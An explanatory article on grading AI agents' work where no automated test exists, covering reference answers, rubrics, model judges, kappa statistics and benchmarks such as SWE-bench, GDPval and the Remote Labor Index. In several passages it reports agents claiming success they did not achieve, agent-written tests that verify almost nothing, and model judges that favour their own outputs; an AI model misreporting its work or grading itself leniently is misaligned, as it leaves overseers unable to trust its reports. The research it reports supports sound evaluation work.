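# Evaluating AI agents' work without automated tests: reference answers, model judges and review loops

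## What does it mean to judge an agent's work without tests?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, a web browser or a code interpreter. Its output is the answer, document, file or changed system it produces at the end. The transcript is the record of every step, tool call and result. For much of what agents now produce, no automated test can determine whether the output is good. People instead compare it with an expert's output, score it against a list of criteria, or ask another language model to judge it.

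An agent's account of its work is weak evidence of what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that books flights. Its transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

### What a test supplies

The best-known automated tests of agents come from software. Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, pairs a problem reported in an open-source Python project with the fix that a human programmer wrote. The agent sees the report and the code from before the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests on the agent's change, without anyone reading the code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passed on the old code and is run again to check that the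 change broke nothing else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

An automated test judges work by criteria that somebody set in advance, and anyone can rerun it at almost no cost. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted in its August 2025 *Research Update* that such tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human. Developers also train models on them by rewarding the attempts that pass. METR therefore expected models to do better on work that a program can check than on other work.

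Automated tests can't check a great deal of work. Sometimes there are too many acceptable answers to match an output against. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mathematics questions with a request for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which thousands of different posts would satisfy. In other cases, people recognise quality but can't reduce it to a formula. METR gives the example of documentation. Anthropic gives the example of research reports, where the meaning of "comprehensive" differs between a market scan and due diligence before an acquisition, and where experts may disagree even about the same report.

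An agent's work can also have effects outside the text. A script can check a database for a flight reservation, but it can't check whether a business plan will work or whether a client will regret following the agent's advice, because those things haven't happened yet when the work is graded.

### What tests miss

Tests also sometimes give wrong verdicts. A false fail rejects an acceptable output, and a false pass accepts an unacceptable one.

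False fails were common among the hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had already screened for bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so they crashed before checking any correct fix that used another name.

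OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose description called for a single space but whose hidden test expected two. OpenAI's audit also found tests so shallow that incomplete fixes could pass.

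METR had looked for false passes a year earlier. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model. On average, 38% of the agent's attempts passed the tests that the human programmers had written. METR's staff then read 15 of the outputs and found that none was mergeable, meaning ready to go into the project's code without substantial further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the finding about false passes rests on those four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and in one the core function was still wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, for tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average.

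Four cases, judged by people who did not maintain the projects, are thin evidence. In March 2026, METR published a much larger study in which four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). These came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged years before, so the maintainers did not know which ones were written by AI.

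Maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, even though all of them had previously been merged into the code. METR therefore used 68% as the baseline, treating it as the highest acceptance rate good patches could achieve under this procedure, and divided the agents' results by it. A model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after that correction, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers replaced the automated grader. Maintainers rejected some changes for style, and others because they broke other code or failed to solve the reported problem.

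METR cautions that the result does not establish a limit on what the models could do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's objections and try again. Better prompting might also remove many of the faults. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they usually rely on, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but this difference disappeared when it kept only the leading model of each period.

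False fails like those OpenAI found were rare in METR's study. Among the 27 issues where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, METR found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. Both findings can be true if bad tests are concentrated in the tasks that a strong model keeps failing, which are the tasks OpenAI examined.

All five models are now old. For newer ones, the nearest evidence comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, which asked maintainers to write down what "mergeable" means in their own projects. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that this grading has a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each criterion carries a weight, and an output that fails any "blocker" criterion gets zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and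 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on the harder second version. These are average weighted scores on difficult tasks, so they don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would merge and can't be compared with METR's figures. They do suggest that models still have a lot of room to improve by the maintainers' standard, whereas they get close to the maximum score on test-based benchmarks within months.

Human reviewers also accept flawed work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower, which a measurement would have caught. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. At the time of merging, the ones that would need fixing looked nearly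 the same as the rest. The tests that agents write don't reliably catch such problems either. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) classified 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none, which means the tests can run the code without verifying what it does.

### Three places a standard can come from

Without a test, an evaluator has to judge an agent's work by some other standard. Krumdick and colleagues published a question about a telephone lease, along with an expert's answer, that is small enough to illustrate the options.

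Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. What should her accounts show for the year ending 31 December 2023? IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, permits a business to charge the payments for cheap items such as telephones as an expense, spread over the lease.

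- Total payments: $3,000 + $9,000 + $9,000 = $21,000
- Expense per month: $21,000 / 24 = $875
- Expense from April to December: 9 × $875 = $7,875
- Paid so far: $3,000
- Accrued, meaning owed for use of the telephones but not yet paid: $7,875 − $3,000 = $4,875

Suppose an agent reports an expense of $3,000 because it recorded the cash paid instead of the cost of nine months' use. The answer understates the expense by $4,875, even if it is fluent, well laid out and correct about which accounting standard applies.

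A script that searched for "7,875" would catch this error. But it would also accept an answer that reached the right figure by a wrong method, and it might reject one that was slightly off because of rounding. Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to reject the first kind of answer and accept the second. If an answer left out something the expert had included, the graders had to decide whether the missing part was crucial. A string search can't make that decision about an answer that gives $7,875 but never mentions the accrual.

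A grader can judge an agent's work against a reference, which is an answer or piece of work for that one task, usually by an expert. A grader who has the expert's calculation needs little knowledge of accounting to see that an answer of $3,000 doesn't match one of $7,875. For larger pieces of work, the grader compares the whole deliverable with the reference.

It can also be a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. For the lease, a rubric might give points for spreading $21,000 evenly over 24 months, for the expense of $7,875 and for the accrual of $4,875. A rubric can leave the answer's wording and layout open, so it is useful when many different outputs would be acceptable, but it covers only what its writer thought to list.

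A grader who has neither must rely on their own knowledge. Given only the question and the agent's answer, they must already know how IFRS 16 works or figure it out. A grader who confuses cash with cost, as the agent did, will accept the $3,000 figure. In practice graders combine these sources, since even a person following a rubric uses their own knowledge to decide whether an answer meets a criterion.

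### Judges, reviewers and the measurement of error

The judge is the person or model whose verdict counts as the result. A reviewer is a person or model whose comments go back to the agent so it can revise its work. On the lease question, a judge writes "incorrect" and the evaluation ends, while a reviewer might ask the agent to check whether the expense has to equal the cash paid, then wait for a new answer. One person can do both, such as a maintainer who asks for changes and later merges the result. In METR's study, the maintainers were only judges, because their comments never reached the agents.

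Researchers usually test a judge by having experts grade the same outputs and counting how often the verdicts match. This rate, called agreement, can be very misleading. If the experts pass 90 of 100 outputs, a judge that passes every output without reading it agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

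κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement, p_e, is the product of the two graders' "pass" rates plus the product of their "fail" rates. For the judge that passes everything, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

Two more hypothetical judges review the same 100 outputs. Judge B catches six of the ten bad ones and wrongly rejects four good ones. Judge C catches all ten and wrongly rejects eight good ones.

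| Judge | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes everything) | 90% | 90% | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| B | 92% | 82% | 0.56 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 90 |
| C | 92% | 75.6% | 0.67 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 90 |

Agreement is nearly the same for all three judges and identical for B and C. Kappa distinguishes them better, but it still combines two kinds of error into one number. The last two columns report these errors separately. The false pass rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts (40% for B), and the false fail rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects (about 9% for C). Which matters more depends on the use. In a company's accounts, for example, a false fail means somebody has to recheck a correct entry, while a false pass leaves a wrong figure in the books.

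Kappa also measures agreement with another grader, who may be wrong. A model that matched METR's maintainers on every patch would have a kappa of 1, but it would reject nearly a third of the human-written patches that the projects had merged.

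## How is an output graded against an expert's reference?

A reference can be a single figure, a paragraph of advice or a folder of design files, so graders compare outputs with references in different ways. They may check only the final answer, look for the main thing the expert did, count how many of the expert's points the output includes, or compare the two pieces of work side by side. These methods give similar results when an output closely matches the reference, but their results differ when the output is incomplete, or valid but unlike the reference.

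The telephone lease can show how. The expert spreads $21,000 of payments over 24 months, so Abigail's accounts for 2023 show an expense of $7,875 and an accrual of $4,875. Suppose three agents answer differently:

- **The cash answer** gives an expense of $3,000, the amount Abigail had paid by then. It is wrong.
- **The incomplete answer** gives the correct expense of $7,875 but never mentions the accrual.
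- **The asset answer** is valid but different. IFRS 16 permits the expert's treatment but doesn't require it. Abigail could instead record the right to use the telephones as an asset and the remaining payments as a debt, as businesses do for most leases. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, her accounts would show about $7,400 of depreciation and $630 of interest, or $8,030 in total.

### Matching the final answer

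In the simplest procedure, the judge extracts the final answer from the output, then decides whether it is equivalent to the reference. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for such a judge. SAGE produces practice questions for search agents, which answer questions by looking through many documents. One agent writes a question and its answer, a second agent running on the same model searches for the answer, and a judge running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash decides whether the two answers match. The reference comes from a model rather than an expert, but the grading works the same way.

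The judge receives the question, the response and a list of correct answers. It copies out the response's final answer, or writes "None" if there isn't an exact one. It then explains whether that answer differs from the reference in any way that matters, and ends with "yes" or "no". Numbers may be slightly off, and extra detail is fine. The answer may also miss a minor point if it clearly refers to the same thing as the reference. The judge must grade by the reference even if the reference seems wrong, and must not try to solve the problem or argue for an answer that isn't on the list.

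The cash answer fails this test because $3,000 is far from $7,875. An answer of $7,880 passes because the difference is only rounding. An answer of $7,875 reached through a faulty calculation also passes, because the judge compares only the final answers.

The judge could accept or reject the incomplete answer. The prompt requires the response to cover all the points in the reference but allows a minor omission, so the judge has to decide whether leaving out the accrual is minor. Krumdick and colleagues' human graders faced the same decision.

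The evaluator also has to write the reference carefully, because under this prompt an output passes if it matches any answer on the list. The expense and the accrual have to be a single entry, or an agent could pass by giving only one of them. Commas separate the entries, so a judge might also read "7,875" as two answers, 7 and 875.

The asset answer is valid, but it fails unless the evaluator put it on the list beforehand. Xu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by instructing the question-writing agent not to write "how" or "why" questions and to make each answer short and unique.

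Even so, a mismatch didn't always mean that the search agent was wrong. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash analyse cases in which the search agent never reached the reference answer. It attributed 54% of them to failed searches, 20% to other mistakes by the search agent, 19% to errors by the question-writing agent and 7% to ambiguous questions.

### Comparing the core action

Many outputs don't end in a single answer. A reply to a customer might ask for a screenshot, explain a setting or link to a guide, usually between a greeting and an offer of further help. In *SkillForge*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) graded such replies from an AI support agent at Alibaba Cloud against the replies human support staff had sent at the same point in the same conversations. The data covered 3,737 replies in 1,883 support tickets.

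Their judge first extracts the core action from the human reply, meaning the substantive thing the person did, and ignores the boilerplate around it. It summarises the agent's action in the same way, compares the two and gives one of three verdicts:

- *Consistent*: the agent took the same core action, for example by requesting the same information, or solved the problem in another way that fits the ticket's final resolution.
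- *Partially consistent*: the agent went in the right direction but missed key details, or its reply was acceptable but less good than the human one.
- *Inconsistent*: the agent skipped a necessary question, made a factual error or went off topic. Telling the customer to contact support also counts, since the agent is the support.

In one ticket, a customer asked whether a signed link would open a file in private storage. The human's core action was to confirm that it would. The agent's reply was about the same link but didn't answer the question. It asked for error codes and a request ID, which the customer had no reason to provide.

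If the lease expert had written Abigail a friendly letter, the judge would reduce it to "charge $7,875 and accrue $4,875", then grade the cash answer as inconsistent and the incomplete answer as partially consistent. With this middle verdict, the judge no longer has to decide whether the accrual is crucial, but somebody still has to decide how much a partial match should count. Liu and colleagues report both a strict rate, which counts only consistent replies, and a lenient rate, which also counts partially consistent ones.

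This procedure makes it easier for valid alternatives to pass, because Liu and colleagues treat the human reply as one acceptable answer among several. The judge also receives a summary of the whole ticket, including how the problem was finally resolved, and can pass a different reply that fits the resolution. How much a reply can differ depends on how specific the summary is. If the summary recorded only that Abigail had filed accounts that comply with IFRS 16, the asset answer could pass. If it recorded an expense of $7,875, the judge would probably reject that answer. Liu and colleagues also found that human staff often gave different or even contradictory replies to similar tickets, which makes any single reply an unreliable standard.

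To validate the judge, two experts independently labelled a sample of replies. The judge agreed with their consensus more than 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues give neither the sample size nor a kappa, but kappa can be roughly estimated from their other results. When the agent used instructions that their system had drafted from company data, about 61% of its replies were consistent, 6% partially consistent and 33% inconsistent. If the sample had the same mix, chance agreement would be about 48%, and 90% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.8, which is good. However, a consensus is easier to match than a single expert, because it leaves out or settles the cases where the experts disagreed. The agreement rate also doesn't separate false passes from false fails.

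### Counting points

Three verdicts are too coarse for a long report that gets some things right and others wrong. A grader can instead split the reference into separate points and the output into separate claims, then calculate two shares:

coverage = reference points that the output covers / all reference points

support = output claims that the reference supports / all output claims

Researchers also call coverage recall and support precision. Coverage falls when the output leaves something out, and support falls when it adds something that the reference doesn't back up. The SAGE prompt instructs the judge to focus on recall and allows additional detail. That is harmless when answers are short. In a long report, an agent graded on coverage alone could score well by writing down everything it could think of, since unsupported claims wouldn't lower its score.

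The lease reference splits into five points: the exemption for cheap items applies, the payments total $21,000, the monthly expense is $875, the expense for the year is $7,875 and the accrual is $4,875. Here is how the three answers might score:

| Answer | Claims | Coverage | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The exemption applies; payments total $21,000; the expense is $3,000 | 2/5 = 40% | 2/3 = 67% |
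| Incomplete | The exemption applies; payments total $21,000; the monthly expense is $875; the expense for the year is $7,875; the expense lowers taxable profit; a renewal would need a new calculation | 4/5 = 80% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Asset | Payments total $21,000; the lease creates an asset and a debt; depreciation is $7,400; interest is $630; the total charge is $8,030 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/5 = 20% |

The cash answer and the incomplete answer get the same support score, although one of them is wrong about the most important figure. A simple count gives the expense no more weight than the background facts. Evaluators can correct this by weighting the points, which makes the reference similar to a rubric.

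The scores also depend on how the grader divides the text. If the total and the monthly expense counted as one point, the incomplete answer would cover three of four points, and its coverage would drop from 80% to 75%. Evaluators who want to compare agents therefore need to settle the list of points before grading.

The incomplete answer scores lower on support because of its comments about tax and renewal, which may well be true. A grader could check such claims against other evidence, such as tax rules or the documents that the agent cited. Support would then measure whether the claims are true instead of whether the expert mentioned them, but the grader would need more time and knowledge.

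The asset answer gets the lowest scores of the three, below an answer that is wrong. It shares few points with the reference because it takes a different approach from the start. Counting shared points works well when good outputs overlap heavily, but it can score a valid alternative below an answer with a careless mistake.

### Comparing whole deliverables

A slide deck or an animation is hard to grade point by point, so a grader can instead compare the whole deliverable with the expert's and judge whether it is at least as good. Because the expert's version is not treated as an answer key, the agent's can be rated better.

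OpenAI used this procedure for office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and a professional's deliverable. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation received the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model tried each task three times, and three experts graded every attempt.

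The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Work that lost could still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts GPT-5's losing deliverables, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new graders thought the model's work was better than the human's.

A valid output that differs from the reference can do well here, since the experts don't need to match it to anything. But the outcome depends on each expert's preferences. The experts considered style and layout as well as correctness, and they could sometimes guess where a deliverable came from. For example, xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

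Because expert grading is slow and expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. These percentages come from a special formula. Each grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's is better. If H is the human grader's score and A the automated grader's, then

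agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

Two graders who choose opposite winners score 0 for agreement, and they score 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. If a weak model lost 80% of its comparisons and never tied, a grader that always preferred the expert's work would score 80%. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the experts' and less likely to win.

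The five-point gap between 66% and 71% therefore makes the automated grader look closer to an expert than it may be, because even a careless grader would often agree with experts. The automated grader also agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that model judges favour their own outputs. Of the 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 that it couldn't grade reliably, such as those that required internet access, and they still recommend using human experts as graders.

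As of June 2026, Epoch AI still described GDPval's scoring as a blinded comparison by an expert, with a win, tie or loss as the result. Artificial Analysis runs an outside version, the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess that estimates strength from the results of pairwise contests. In early June 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890 and GPT-5.5 at 1,769. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the higher-rated model would win about two comparisons in three. A gap between two models can't show whether either does the job as well as a professional.

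#### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio production. Scale Labs developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional at least 11.5 hours. Ten projects are public, and Scale Labs uses the other 230 for scoring.

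An evaluator opens both deliverables and judges whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as meeting the brief at least as well as the professional's. The evaluator scores the work 1 (fails), 2 (meets the standard) or 3 (exceeds it). Three evaluators grade independently and the majority decides. The headline result is the automation rate, the share of projects that score 2 or 3. A logo that looks nothing like the reference can pass if it suits the brief. However, work that a less demanding client would have accepted can fail if it doesn't match the professional's quality.

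Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this figure isn't comparable to the 71% between GDPval's experts. Scale Labs' evaluators were in effect deciding between yes and no, and when the index came out the answer was almost always no. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree on 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of them, slightly more than Scale Labs reported.

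This doesn't mean the evaluators were guessing, because individual evaluators may accept work more often than a majority of three does. If each accepted 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and a 94.4% agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.41. In either case, most of the agreement was about clearly bad work. GDPval's experts often chose between deliverables of similar quality, and could also call a tie. Their 71% compares individual experts, whereas Scale Labs obtained its figure with majority votes. As agents improve, the Remote Labor Index will contain more close calls, and agreement may well fall even if the evaluators are just as careful.

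In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Besides using better models, the newer agents could operate desktop applications, work for up to 24 hours and spend $50 or $150 per project, compared with the original limit of $30.

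Scale Labs runs the manual evaluations for the index, and a new score is comparable with the earlier ones only if human evaluators graded it by the same procedure. The choice of grader can make a large difference, as the Center for AI Safety discovered when it built an automated judge. This judge was itself an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications. The Center tuned its pass threshold on four older models until its overall pass rate was close to the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer ones:

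| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it overstated the newer ones' success by a factor of two to three. The Center blames the judge's weak command of professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to see the flaws. The threshold that worked for older agents, whose failures were more obvious, was too lenient for the newer ones.

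### Narrow questions and totals in code

*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), uses no human graders. It contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, including machining, finance and radiology. Experts supply the references, which are kept in a folder the agent cannot open. Wherever possible, a script scores the output against the reference without a judge. In a plastics task, for instance, the script checks whether each number from the agent's simulation is within 1% of the reference.

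One machining task combines two kinds of check. A script first tests whether the agent's cutting path would make the tool collide with something. If it would, the score is zero. Otherwise, the script samples points on the finished surface and measures how far they are from the reference shape:

score = 0.70 × share of points within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share of points within 2 mm

If 90% of the points are within 0.3 mm and all of them are within 2 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.93.

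Only 6.8% of the publicly released task types use a model judge, mainly for images and video. The judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions, usually by comparing the output with a fixed reference, and code calculates the score from the answers. When the task is to rebuild an existing game, the judge checks screenshots to see whether the map layout and the player's status match the original. Some questions are gates, where a "no" sets the whole score to zero.

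Sun and colleagues restrict model judges because a new version of the judge might grade differently and change the ranking of agents without anyone noticing. They think a general question about whether the work looks right is too vague to separate correct outputs from nearly correct ones. Scripts are also free to rerun.

Some of their questions are broader than this approach suggests. For one 3D modelling task, the judge decides whether "the whole object" is "coherent and complete enough to pass", which leaves it about as much discretion as a general prompt would. With narrow questions, though, a fault that no question covers won't affect the score.

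A valid output that departs from the reference usually loses marks in this benchmark. Sun and colleagues mainly avoid this by excluding tasks that have many good solutions. Their guidelines reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task but accept reproducing a particular game, whose map and characters a script can compare with the original. Expert reviewers also check that the tolerances are neither too tight nor too loose. The resulting scores are easy to reproduce, but they measure how well an agent can reach a result an expert has already fixed. An agent that designed a better game would get no credit for it, whereas the human graders of GDPval or the Remote Labor Index could prefer its work to the expert's.

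## Does a reference make a model judge more accurate?

When a question has one right answer, a correct reference usually makes a model judge much more accurate. The improvement is largest on questions the judge would get wrong itself. But writing a good reference takes an expert's time, and a wrong or incomplete one causes new grading errors.

### Judging with and without an expert's answer

The most detailed evidence comes from Krumdick and colleagues. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions for the study, including the one about the telephone lease, and each question and its reference took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark for chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses.

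Three people who could see the reference graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". They rejected a response if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues then dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, so the results leave out the hardest cases.

Five of the six models also served as judges. A judge read a question and one response, reasoned about them, and ruled the response correct or incorrect. It did this five times, and the majority verdict counted. Each judge did this with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table gives the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between each judge and the human graders, first for all questions and then for those the judge itself had answered incorrectly.

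| Judge | All: none | All: own answer | All: human | Missed: none | Missed: own answer | Missed: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

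Every judge did best with the human reference. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, went from little better than chance to close agreement with the graders (0.81) on the questions it had answered incorrectly. The 0.81 is uncertain, and a reworded prompt gave 0.67. But without a reference, GPT-4o scored only 0.10 with the reworded prompt, so the improvement was still large.

A weak judge with good references could also outscore a stronger judge without them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, scored 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.47 with no references and 0.52 with its own answers as references. In an easier version of the task, where the judge had to choose between a right and a wrong response, Qwen no longer outscored GPT-4o with self-written references.

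These figures probably make the human references look somewhat better than they are. The graders were told to treat the reference as correct even if they found a mistake in it, so a judge given the same reference was working from the same text as the graders it was compared with. For example, the asset answer to the lease question is valid but gives $8,030 instead of $7,875. The graders and the judge would both mark it incorrect, and the study would count that as agreement. Such cases were probably rare, because the professionals chose questions they thought had a single unambiguous answer.

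### Why the judge's own ability matters

A judge without a reference has to rely on its own knowledge, which can be wrong, as when the grader confuses cash with cost and accepts $3,000 for the lease. That would explain why references helped most on the questions a judge had missed.

However, this explanation may not account for all of the gap in kappa between the questions a judge got right and those it missed. When one model misses a question, other models often miss it too, so more of the responses are wrong, which alone can lower kappa. For example, a judge that passes 95% of good responses and half of bad ones has a kappa of 0.51 if 80% of the responses are good, but 0.26 if only 20% are.

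Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a related problem when they tested 11 judges on 21 tasks. The judges scored much better on questions that they had answered correctly themselves. However, they also tended to pass too many answers. Depending on the judge, the share it passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Passing too many answers causes few errors when most answers are correct, as they usually are on questions that the judge can answer. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was correct, a model's ability to answer a question was only weakly related to its ability to judge someone else's answer.

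A judge can know the answer to a question and still pass a wrong response. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, a human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.46 to 0.59 even on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. The references clearly helped when the judge graded the same responses with different references. This comparison is more reliable than one between questions, because only the reference changes.

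### Newer judges

All five of these judges are old models. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, and a current model would probably do better and depend less on references. But evaluators usually want to test agents on work that is hard for current models, and that work is likely to be hard for the judge too.

Recent studies still find that judges are too lenient without a reference. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and where human verdicts were available, the reversals generally brought the judges closer to them. Judges can also be lenient when they give scores instead of verdicts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*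 (2025) found that the scores of 12 judges bunched near the top of the scale.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared giving a judge a reference with giving it the source material that an answer should be based on. The reference helped on questions with a single right answer.

Paying for a better judge did not make up for missing information. Kumar and colleagues used three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad outputs the judge catches and the share of good outputs it passes, so chance is 0.5. When the task was to check claims against a text, the best judge scored 0.587 without the text, and the worst scored 0.775 with it.

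News summaries gave the opposite result for references. A judge that had a correct reference summary but not the article scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither. Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a judge that treats every difference from the reference as a fault will report errors that don't exist.

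### Letting the judge answer first

Human references are expensive, so an evaluator might instead ask the judge to answer the question first and then grade outputs against its own answer, as Lin and colleagues recommend. In their tests, this raised the correlation between how well a model answers and how well it judges by 0.35 on average. That makes it easier to choose a judge. An evaluator can give several models questions with known answers and pick the one that gets the most right, instead of having people grade a set of outputs and checking which model agrees with them.

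Giving a judge its own answers as references also raised its overall kappa in four of five cases in Krumdick and colleagues' main results, and in all five with the reworded prompt. Phi 4's kappa rose the most, from 0.27 to 0.47, but stayed at 0.03 on the questions it had missed. One likely reason for the overall gain is that a judge with a wrong answer in its prompt rejects most responses that differ from it, and many responses to hard questions are wrong anyway. The judge is right about those by accident, but it also rejects correct responses to the same questions and passes any response that repeats its own mistake.

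The method therefore only works if the judge answers the questions well. When GPT-4o had to pick the right response from a pair, using its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. At GPT-4o's accuracy, about 51 of the 160 finance references would have been wrong.

Using the judge's own answer as the reference is especially risky when the agent and the judge run on the same model. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, judges passed their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect ones, and the gap was particularly large when they had no reference or only their own answer as one. If the model misunderstands IFRS 16, the same wrong figure would appear in both the agent's output and the reference.

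Having people check machine-written references takes less work than writing references by hand. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its verified answers as references for all five judges. Kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference. The reference's correctness therefore mattered more than who wrote it, though the person checking it still has to know enough accounting to do so.

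### Faulty and incomplete references

Krumdick and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong references on the same questions. People edited the experts' answers to reach a false conclusion while keeping their style. Kappa dropped to 0.21, well below the 0.46 with no reference. With a reference from an unrelated question, kappa was 0.50. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct responses, as expected if they followed the wrong references, but they sometimes disregarded the reference and passed a correct response.

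Real benchmarks contain such references too. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 had either a wrong final answer or a right one with invalid reasoning. They rewrote these before running their own experiments.

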